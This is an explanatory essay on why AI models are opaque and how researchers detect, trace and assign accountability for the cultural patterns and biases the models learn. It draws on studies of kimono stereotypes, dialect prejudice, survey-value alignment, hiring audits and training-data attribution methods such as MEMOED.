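# Opacity of AI Models and Accountability for Learned Cultural Patterns and Biases

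## What makes an AI model opaque, and what counts as a cultural pattern?

AI models that generate text or images learn from very large collections of human writing and pictures. Along with grammar and facts, they absorb cultural patterns, which are regular associations between a group of people and certain objects, customs, values, words or traits. In *Global AI cultures*, Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025) follow the critic Raymond Williams in defining culture broadly as the ideas, customs and social behaviour that make up a way of life. They always treat cultures as plural, because nations differ and so do groups within a nation. The training material covers these cultures very unevenly. Natale and colleagues point out that a rather homogeneous part of humanity produced most of it, much of it in English.

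Some of the resulting patterns are harmless, some insult people, and some may deprive them of a job. Anyone who wants to complain about one soon encounters opacity, which means that people cannot tell why a model produces what it does, and often the company that trained it cannot either.

### How a model comes to hold an association

A language model is a program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). The calculation runs on weights, billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, runs the program over an enormous body of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. For every prediction the training software computes a penalty:

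loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

The penalty is small if the model gave the actual token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The software then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂loss/∂weight

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The software then repeats the procedure on the next batch of text.

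The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has documented one such model in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but has not yet gone through post-training, the later stages in which example answers, ratings and rewards shape how the model responds. In post-training, Olmo 3 first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally receives rewards, many of them for answers that a program can check.

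Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the pretraining total. But post-training has more influence than its volume suggests. The Allen Institute made two models from the same base, one that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly. Developers also order the stages of post-training differently. Among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, the open model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning (the stage with rewards) before it learns from pairs of answers, while Olmo learns from the pairs first.

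Suppose one pretraining text is a travel article about Kyoto in which a woman wears a kimono. Training on the article adjusts nearly all the weights, making "kimono" slightly more probable after words about Japan. Recipes, court rulings and football reports adjust the same weights. At the end of training, each weight equals its random starting value plus the sum of all the adjustments. The individual adjustments cannot be recovered from that sum, just as nobody can tell whether 12 came from 7 + 5 or from 20 − 8. Each adjustment also depended on the weights left by earlier ones, so the article's contribution is not a fixed quantity that could be subtracted afterwards. The weights would also have no room for a separate record of each text, since the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on roughly 850 tokens for every weight it has.

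The association reliably affects what the model writes, but the weights contain no entry for "kimono" and no record of the texts it came from. Image models learn from captioned pictures through similar gradual adjustment, with the same result.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three conditions that people conflate when they call an algorithm opaque: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and a mismatch between how machines compute and how people reason.

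Secrecy is the most familiar source of opacity. A company or state agency hides how its system works to keep competitors from copying it or people from gaming it. Many developers of leading models publish neither weights nor training data. Others publish only the weights, which Ettinger and colleagues distinguish from a fully open release that also includes the data, code and intermediate versions. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, either to everyone or, when there is a good reason for confidentiality, to an auditor who will keep the information private.

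Disclosure does little for most people, because they cannot read code. Burrell's remedy was education. People who will never learn to program need someone trained to read the code for them, such as a technically competent journalist or a regulator with engineers on its staff.

The mismatch remains even when a skilled reader has full access to the model. One of Burrell's examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe an 8 as two loops, one above the other, but the network does not divide the task into loops and strokes, and its internal numbers correspond to nothing that a person would name. Publishing those numbers or taking a programming course does not make them interpretable. A simpler model might help, as might a tool that translates part of the computation into human terms, or a decision to keep such systems out of areas where people are owed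 reasons.

Burrell was writing about classifiers that are tiny by present standards, and the mismatch has worsened as models have grown. Olmo 3 is a nearly pure example of it. Anyone with the skills can download the model and search its training text for kimonos, but still not find in its 32 billion numbers why it described a particular Korean student as wearing one. It matters which obstacle is at work in a given dispute, because a company can blame the mismatch when the real obstacle is its own secrecy. Although nobody can read the weights, the company may still know which texts it collected.

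### Pattern, bias and harm

A model that put every East Asian character in a kimono would exaggerate a pattern that users have already met. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea to make pictures of attractive East Asian women with three image models (DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3) and to point out anything that seemed biased in the 675 results. One Japanese participant asked for a mother playing with her children and got a woman in a kimono, although mothers do not generally wear kimonos to the park. Another asked for a Japanese woman and got Chinese dress. A Korean participant got umbrellas that looked entirely Japanese to a Korean eye. Language models make the same kind of mistake in text. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that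 the older OLMo-7B describes Koreans wearing kimonos, although its training text ties the garment to Japan.

A model that nearly always dresses East Asian characters in kimonos shows a cultural pattern. Researchers can establish this by counting, without judging whether the kimonos are appropriate. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) had DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview depict people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working at a laptop, then counted the images that showed traditional dress. It appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 images overall and in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa.

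A pattern is a cultural bias if it misrepresents, neglects or disadvantages a group, judged against a stated standard, and the judgment depends heavily on which standard is used. The kimono is wrong for almost everyone if the standard is what people in Tokyo wear on a weekday. If the standard is national dress, it suits the Japanese characters but is plainly wrong for the Koreans, whose traditional dress is the hanbok. If the standard is how often the training texts mention kimonos in connection with Japan, the model may not deviate at all. The activity matters too, since traditional dress may well be accurate at a family meal but is much harder to defend on a jogger. Alsudais dealt with this by adding a second label for clothes impractical for the activity, which applied to 15.9% of the jogging and soccer pictures.

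In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. They argued that calling something a bias is a value judgement, and that anyone who makes it should state their reasons.

A harm also requires that somebody ends up worse off. The researcher Kate Crawford described two ways this happens in a 2017 keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", which Gizmodo reported on. In an allocative harm, a system distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs and credit, unfairly between groups. In a representational harm, a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

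The kimono example is primarily a representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping and erasure in ways that fit it closely. Stereotyping means treating the members of a group as alike, as different from outsiders, and as authentic members only if they have a certain trait. A model does this when it puts all Japanese women in kimonos. Erasure means treating distinct groups as though they were the same, as happens to the Koreans in this example, whose country Japan ruled as a colony until 1945. Blodgett and colleagues classified papers under stereotyping if they dealt with negative generalisations, whereas Corvi and colleagues also include neutral and flattering ones, so an elegant kimono counts under their definition.

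Corvi and colleagues go further, arguing that such an output does harm as soon as the system produces it, because reproducing a picture of a social hierarchy helps to reinforce that hierarchy. This is the weaker part of their account. One image that one person sees and deletes can hardly reinforce it much, and the effect of millions of images should be measured rather than settled by definition.

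The same association could cost people money. Alsudais also had three automatic scoring systems rate how well each picture matched its prompt. When the prompt named a country, pictures with traditional dress scored higher on average, though the difference was modest (80.0 against 74.4 out of 100 with GPT-4.1 mini). If a photo agency ranked its stock with such a score, pictures of Saudis in ordinary clothes would move down the list, and the people who pose for them could lose work. This hypothetical loss would be an allocative harm. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers gave allocative harms as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

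### What an accountability claim has to show

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability narrowly enough to check case by case. Everyday use of the word does little more than praise decent institutions. Under Bovens's definition, an actor (a person or organisation) must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, damages or a ruined reputation, though the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens argued that without any prospect of consequences, the actor is merely providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. For example, anyone can examine the Allen Institute's release, but the release does not oblige anyone to explain or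 justify their conduct.

With AI models, the actor is usually the developer or the deployer (the organisation that uses the model on people, such as an employer who screens applicants with it). The actor has to explain its own conduct, which it can do even if the model is opaque. A developer that doesn't know why its model draws kimonos can still say which pictures it collected, what it tested before release and how it responded to complaints.

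A claim against such an actor requires showing that the pattern exists, that it came from a particular source, and that someone could have acted otherwise. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen making a similar point, that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Opacity makes each of these three things harder to show, in a different way.

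A single output with a kimono in it doesn't show that the pattern exists, since it may be chance. Nobody can look the pattern up in the weights, so someone has to generate hundreds of outputs and count how many show it. This takes skill and money, and a closed model also requires the provider's cooperation. Alsudais had to leave South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar out of the sample because OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts.

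The origin of a pattern is harder to establish. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies seven points at which harm can enter a machine-learning system, from data collection to final use, and some of them lie outside the model's weights. With DALL-E 3, for example, OpenAI's software automatically rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it, and Alsudais found that it had added the word "traditional" to 88% of the cooking prompts. Across all five activities, the word appeared in half of the rewritten prompts that led to pictures with traditional dress and in a sixth of the others. The rewriting probably contributes to the pattern, but the added word cannot be the whole cause, because half of the prompts that led to traditional dress did not contain it. Alsudais could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google's interface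 did not return any rewritten prompts. This opacity comes from secrecy, and disclosure would remove it. When a pattern originates in the weights, disclosure only makes it possible to use methods that try to trace an output back to particular training documents.

Whether someone could have acted otherwise depends partly on that origin. If a rewriting step inserts an unwanted word, the developer can change the instruction in an afternoon. If the pattern comes from pretraining, the thorough fix is to retrain on different data, which for the larger Olmo 3 would take about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips; its post-training took about nine days. Developers can also say they did not foresee the pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, how and why models come to behave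 in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to deserve blame. But a developer can observe a pattern without having predicted it. The clothing study has one author, who used the companies' public interfaces, and both companies could have run the same test before release.

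## How can anyone show that a model has a cultural bias?

Counting kimonos shows that a pattern exists, but calling the pattern a bias requires comparing it with something else. Researchers mostly do this in one of two ways. They give a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real people, or they send it the same request twice and change only a cultural cue, such as a name or a dialect. Both methods require only the ability to query the model, so outsiders can use them too.

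### Comparing a model with survey respondents

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family and politics since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map countries along two axes. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation, quality of life), and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country's average answers determine its position on the map.

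Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which the journal PNAS Nexus published in 2024, put five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, asked the ten questions, and for all but GPT-3 repeated this with nine rewordings of the instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They converted the answers into coordinates as they had done for the human respondents, and measured how far each model lay from each of 107 countries and territories:

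distance = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, with an average distance of 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression and most resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The researchers then told the models that they had been born in a particular country and lived there. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to 1.57 and the distance from Jordan to 0.36. But the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o's default answers were much closer to those of Finns than the answers it gave when imitating a Finn. The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two populations can occupy the same point on the map and still disagree about a good deal.

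### Changing only the dialect

A survey question makes its subject obvious, and developers can train a model to answer such questions inoffensively. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for prejudice that direct questions would miss. It adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

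The models read short texts in African American English or in standard American English, with no mention of race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. With paired texts, the score for an adjective is an average over all the pairs:

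association = average of log [p(adjective | African American English text) / p(adjective | standard English text)]

A score above zero means the dialect makes the adjective more probable. Both texts in a pair have the same meaning, so the difference must come from the dialect's wording. The study used 2,019 such pairs, plus a set of unpaired tweets that gave consistent results.

"Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the adjectives that three older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, associated most strongly with the dialect. American participants in studies from 1933 and 1951 had picked the same three adjectives for African Americans. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

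Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a single text by the defendant was the only evidence, eight model versions convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, those eight and another four, all versions of T5, chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. No court works like these trials, so the percentages are little guide to how much harm a real system would do, but they do show the direction of the effect.

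The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, is more useful for designing a test. When the question named African Americans, the favourability of the adjectives for them rose from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. For the dialect, it barely changed (−1.15 and −1.03). A developer who asked only the direct question would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

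### How much of the result comes from the question

Survey comparisons assume that a model has a fairly stable position. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the option's number instead of its text, neither of which affects the meaning. Yet the models' average answers often moved further than the typical gap between a country and the international average (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

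They found similar instability in a hiring task built from 600 pairs of cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten so that the two letters in each pair expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models to reason before rating the letters greatly changed their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks but hardly changed their preference about hierarchy.

Khan and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as people from a given country. Even after software had optimised the instruction using real survey answers, the models' answers were 1.94 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. On average, people from another country would have been a better guide to a country's views than the models were. This is compatible with the improvement that Tao and colleagues measured, because a model's answers can move closer to a population's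 answers and still be a poor substitute for them.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier test had forced the model to choose between two countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time, and they concluded that the format had largely created the preference. They may be right, but the models in the dialect study also gave impeccable answers when the subject was obvious, which is a reason for caution. Whether the forced choice or the neutral answer matters more depends on the use, since a program that has to rank two applicants has no neutral option.

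Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study on 12 models, with 30 wordings of the instruction in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For every model and question they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over random repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the ratio was greater than 1. Changing the tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the original study. Even so, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expressive half.

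These findings are consistent because the "signal" is the difference between models, so a high ratio means that the test does not reliably distinguish one model from another. If every model shares a Western lean, the differences between them will be small and the ratio high, even though the lean is real. The general claim that these models lean towards self-expression has therefore held up, but a claim such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland" deserves much less trust.

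Later studies have used better designs, some of which change how researchers collect answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, ran each questionnaire many times with some randomness and treated each run like a respondent. With a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022. Taking only the model's most probable continuation gave 0.188, which is larger than the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069).

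Libovický also checked whether answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral set-up that best matched the American averages had a pattern of correlations further from the human one (1.62) than any two of the human populations were from each other (at most 0.95). *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise argues that representing a population means reproducing its disagreements and the links between its opinions. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) adds factual questions as a control, which helps separate a model's general sensitivity to wording from instability in its opinions.

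Even when a model's survey answers are stable, they may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that the values models expressed when asked correlated only weakly with their behaviour in scenarios where those values were at stake.

### What tests of newer models have found

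Newer models can describe national opinion fairly well. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to estimate how a country's adults would divide among the possible answers to each question, and averaged ten replies per question. The estimates generally placed 40 countries close to their latest surveyed positions, though several years behind. They understated how much countries had changed and rarely reproduced reversals in the direction of change. This result does not overturn the older finding about default answers, because a model that can describe Jordanian opinion when asked about Jordan may still give answers closer to Finnish opinion when no country is named.

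In hiring, the bias that researchers expected has largely gone, at least for names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real American job postings. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model had to say yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

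gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

None of the later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues used a single prompt and had the models judge one candidate at a time, so the criticism by Khan and colleagues also applies to their study. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a separate replication that had a similar result. Vohra and Ravikiran, who ran the replication, fixed their analysis in advance and varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and whether the model rated or ranked people affected the results about as much as the demographic cues did.

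The evidence on dialect is less reassuring. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 15 pairs of sentences and asked whether the writer of each sentence was a janitor or a software engineer. It chose janitor for 14 of the sentences in African American English and 8 of those in standard English. In the hiring audit, the same model had slightly favoured Black names, by 0.70 points. This contrast needs a much larger test, because 15 pairs are very few and some differ in tone as well as dialect ("tired as hell" against "exhausted"). Still, it resembles the difference Hofmann and colleagues found between how a model behaves when race is obvious and when only dialect hints at it.

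Comparing dialects side by side seems to increase bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three somewhat older models rate paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When DeepSeek-V3 rated both tweets together, the standardised gap between the dialects grew by about 52% on average. Stating which dialect a tweet was in often widened the gap further, which the researchers present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier study named African Americans as a group and the later one named a dialect. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favourably while still giving low ratings to the dialect some of them speak. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that naming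 a dialect produced more bias than using it.

### Choosing the standard

For job applications, it seems obvious that identical applicants should get the same answer. By that standard, Gao and colleagues also count a gap in favour of Black names as a failure. Equal treatment doesn't work as a test for the kimono example, because a model that dressed Japanese and Korean characters identically would pass. Equal treatment can also favour one group's norm. To shrink the dialect gap, Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. They deny treating standard English as the norm, but their training target uses it as the reference point.

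A national average is harder to defend as a standard. Two of the ten map questions ask how far homosexuality and abortion can be justified. In a country where most respondents call homosexuality unjustifiable, a model that agrees with them scores well, even though it repeats the majority's prejudice to gay users there. The tester could use human rights principles as the standard instead, but would have to defend that moral choice.

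No point on the map is neutral either, since even the middle is a particular set of views about God, abortion and authority. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of most scales, so a country whose true score lies there will look well represented even if the model knows little about it. Refusing to answer removes the evidence without making the model neutral. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, so it could not be placed on the map. Any average also goes out of date, as the countries that Daryani and colleagues tracked over two decades illustrate.

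### From a pattern to its origin

A careful test can show that a named model has a pattern under stated wordings and settings, but not where the pattern came from. Tao and colleagues suggested that the Western lean might come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American development team, and their results fit all three.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the explanation, partly because AceGPT-7B, a model with additional training on Arabic text, did not move closer to Arab countries in its answers. This is weak evidence because AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, which left it without a valid position to compare, and because the researchers asked every question in English. Comparing products from different countries does not isolate the cause either. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found distinct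 cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot, but the companies that made these chatbots may have used different text, raters and instructions. Separating these influences requires changing one at a time or examining the training text.

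## How do cultural patterns get from text into a model?

A model may link kimonos with Japan because the two words often appear together in its training text. Testing this requires a model whose training text outsiders can search. OLMo-7B, the model that described Koreans in kimonos, is one of the few. Li and colleagues developed a procedure called MEMOED to compare the model's sentences with Dolma, its training text. They used the base model, so post-training did not affect what it wrote.

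The researchers had the model continue an unfinished sentence, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The clothing version ended with "is probably wearing". They collected 300 continuations per topic for each of 110 cultures (in practice, countries and territories). Another language model then extracted a total of 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct garments.

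### Which documents count as evidence

A document that contains both "Malaysia" and the name of a dish may have taught the model nothing about the two together. A list of national dishes, for instance, mentions Malaysia once among dozens of other countries. MEMOED therefore starts with a signal-to-noise ratio for each document:

document ratio = log₂ [mentions of the culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε)]

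ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means that the document mentions the culture as often as all other cultures combined, and each additional point doubles the culture's mentions relative to theirs.

If a food blog mentions the coconut rice dish nasi lemak, and names Malaysia six times and other cultures twice, its ratio is log₂(6/2), or about 1.58. A document with a ratio of 0 or above counts as evidence if the culture and the dish occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B processed at once. If the blog named Malaysia twice and other cultures three times, its ratio would be log₂(2/3), or about −0.58. Between −1 and 0, a document counts only if the culture and the dish are within two sentences of each other. Below −1, a document never counts. A blog that named Malaysia once and other cultures three times would have a ratio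 of about −1.58 and be excluded, even if its one sentence on Malaysia were about nasi lemak.

The next step is a contribution score for each pair of culture and item:

contribution score = documents that count for the pair / all documents that mention the item

If 1,000 documents mention nasi lemak and 300 of them count for Malaysia, the score is 0.3. Whether that is high depends on the other cultures for which the model wrote the same dish, so MEMOED converts the score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for those cultures:

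z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose the model wrote nasi lemak for 20 cultures, and it scores 0.30 for Malaysia and 0.01 for each of the other 19. The average is then 0.0245 and the standard deviation about 0.063, which gives Malaysia a z-score of about 4.4. This is above the threshold of 2.6, so nasi lemak would be a memorised item for Malaysia. In the real data, biryani passed the threshold for India, but roast turkey did not pass it for any culture. Z-scores are unreliable for items that the model wrote for five cultures or fewer, so for those Li and colleagues chose the culture with the highest score, as long as it was above 1/110.

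Taken literally, the threshold excludes any item that the model wrote for six or seven cultures, however clear the evidence. The largest possible z-score among n values is √(n − 1), which is only 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven. Similarly, two countries with equally strong claims to a dish can both pass only if the model wrote the dish for at least 16 cultures. The procedure works best for things that belong to one country, but many foods are shared between countries.

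### Four kinds of association

A *memorised association* is one that passes this test, like the kimono for Japan. Li and colleagues call an item a *diffuse association* if the model wrote it for at least 55 of the 110 cultures. Typical examples are jeans, shirts, chicken and rice. They use *cross-culture generalisation* for cases where the model gives one culture an item that it memorised for another, as happened to the Koreans.

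The remaining kind, *weak association generalisation*, covers vaguer words such as "robe", which might be a less specific version of "kimono". To find these, the researchers had a version of OLMo define each memorised item, then looked for other items whose wording overlapped with the definition. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because plenty of texts mention robes without mentioning kimonos, and overlapping wording does not show that the model derived "robe" from "kimono".

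MEMOED measures which cultures' mentions of a food or garment are most concentrated in the training text, and these can differ from the cultures that eat or wear it. The category of cross-culture generalisation therefore includes accurate associations as well as mistakes. A kimono on a Korean is usually a mistake, but Pakistanis do eat biryani, and biryani for Pakistan is in the category because the evidence in the training text points to India. The hijab for Saudi Arabia is included because the evidence points to Iran.

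| Kind of association | Distinct foods (of 2,370) | Share of food responses | Distinct garments (of 1,002) | Share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 1,098 | 4.1% | 258 | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | 98 | 79.2% | 110 | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture | counted as memorised | 11% | counted as memorised | 4% |
| Weak, traced to a memorised item | 713 | 4.9% | 317 | 3.1% |

Memorised items, which rest on a specific link in the model's training text, make up 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments. These percentages count each item once, however often the model wrote it. In the responses themselves, memorised items are rare, and a small set of generic items accounts for most of the mentions.

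Memorisation also varied widely by culture and topic, which the averages don't show. About 42% of the food responses for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad and Tobago. The model had at least one memorised food for 97 of the 110 cultures but a memorised garment for only 45.

Li and colleagues regard the generic answers as undesirable because they are uninformative. That seems right for a writer who wants to know what people eat in Zambia. It is less obvious for the study's prompt about a next-door neighbour's clothes, since jeans and a shirt are a sensible guess wherever the neighbour comes from.

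They also asked 257 people born in eight of the countries and now living in the United States which items were emblematic of their culture. The answers matched MEMOED's memorised items fairly well for clothing (0.85 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for food (0.67). One mismatch was the business suit, a memorised item for Japan, where many people wear one but few would call it emblematic.

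### How much frequency explains

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of a later model, OLMo 2. It found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and the vast majority appear far less.

In the MEMOED data, countries that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The more a country appeared in texts about clothing, the more often its garments turned up in sentences about other countries (0.76), and the correlation for food was similar (0.72). Sentences about poorly documented countries tended to include more food from other countries (−0.52), but there was hardly any such pattern for clothing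 (−0.10).

Frequency also seems to favour the generic garments. Nearly all of them were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the training text as memorised ones, measured by dividing a garment's count by each memorised garment's count and averaging the ratios. The rarest memorised garments raise this average a lot, because dividing by a very small count gives a very large ratio, so the typical gap may well be smaller.

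Some countries don't fit the pattern. The United States is among the most frequently mentioned cultures in Dolma, and the model has memorised many garments associated with it, yet about 96% of the clothing responses for the country were generic. For food, memorised items made up almost 30% of the responses for India but only 11.5% for China, although both countries are well represented. Plenty of text about a culture evidently lets the model learn specific items but doesn't ensure that it uses them.

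To find out why a garment spreads from one culture to another, Li and colleagues extracted the main topics of documents that mention both cultures and the garment. For kimonos, Japan and South Korea, the keywords included "fashion", "asian", "traditional" and "wedding". A model might learn from such articles that kimonos go with East Asian weddings in general. But the keywords for kimonos, Japan and El Salvador included "laptop", "dell" and "martial", which explain nothing. The analysis also needed a comparison with countries for which the model never wrote "kimono", since articles about fashion probably mention those countries too.

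### From co-occurrence to cause

All of this evidence comes from co-occurrence. It shows that the model's associations resemble those in the text, and the resemblance is unlikely to be an accident, but it does not show that the documents MEMOED counted produced those associations. Counting exact words also misses documents that express the same thing differently, a weakness that *LMEnt* (2025) points out in string searches of training data generally. The count would miss an article on "the national dress of Japan" that never uses the word "kimono".

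Researchers can test directly whether particular documents taught a model something by changing those documents and retraining the model. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* for short stretches of OLMo 2's pretraining. They identified facts the model had just learned, such as which city is a country's capital, and replaced every document in the preceding stretch that mentioned both terms, in this case the city and the country. The retrained model knew fewer of these facts, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would, so the replaced documents were only part of the explanation.

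Learning stopped completely only when every document that mentioned *either* term was replaced, which affected between 17% and 44% of the documents instead of less than 5%. Some of what the model learns about a pair of terms apparently comes from texts that never mention them together, or from texts used earlier in training.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested a social association. Their models understood sentences about people at work better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. When the researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions and retrained the models, the gap shrank. This result supports the claim that wording in the training text contributes to a bias better than any correlation could. However, the retraining covered only a brief period early in pretraining, when models learn fastest, and the effect on a finished model could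 be different. None of the experiments involved dishes or dress.

Repeating such an experiment for a whole model and every suspected pattern would take a huge amount of computation, so researchers also use influence functions. These are formulas that estimate how a training example affects a model without retraining it.

### When a very common name is a hard name

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that in Arabic, the names a model has seen most often are not the ones it handles best, so frequency alone does not explain how well it handles a name. They built CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 places, dishes, personal names and other entities, labelled by culture (mainly Arab or Western), with 367 texts into which the entities fit. In the main test, a model reads a text and must pick out the dish, place or person it mentions. The entities and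 texts are all in both Arabic and English, so the researchers could switch the language and keep everything else the same.

With Arabic texts, the model Llama 3.3 identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%. Women's names showed a similar gap in Arabic (77.4% of Western names against 63.4% of Arab ones) and almost none in English. But in Arabic the model did about equally well on Arab and Western food, and slightly better on Arab authors and drinks than on Western ones. The comparison between languages also makes English look a little better than it should, because scores so close to 100% leave hardly any room for a gap. Still, the Arab places were the same in both tests, and the model recognised nearly all of them in English, so the gap in Arabic is not simply a failure to learn that they exist.

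Naous and Xu next estimated how often each name had occurred in training. The developers of these models do not disclose their training text, so Naous and Xu counted names in mC4, a public collection of web pages. The counts are therefore rough, and the same count is used for Llama, Qwen and every other model, although their real training data surely differ.

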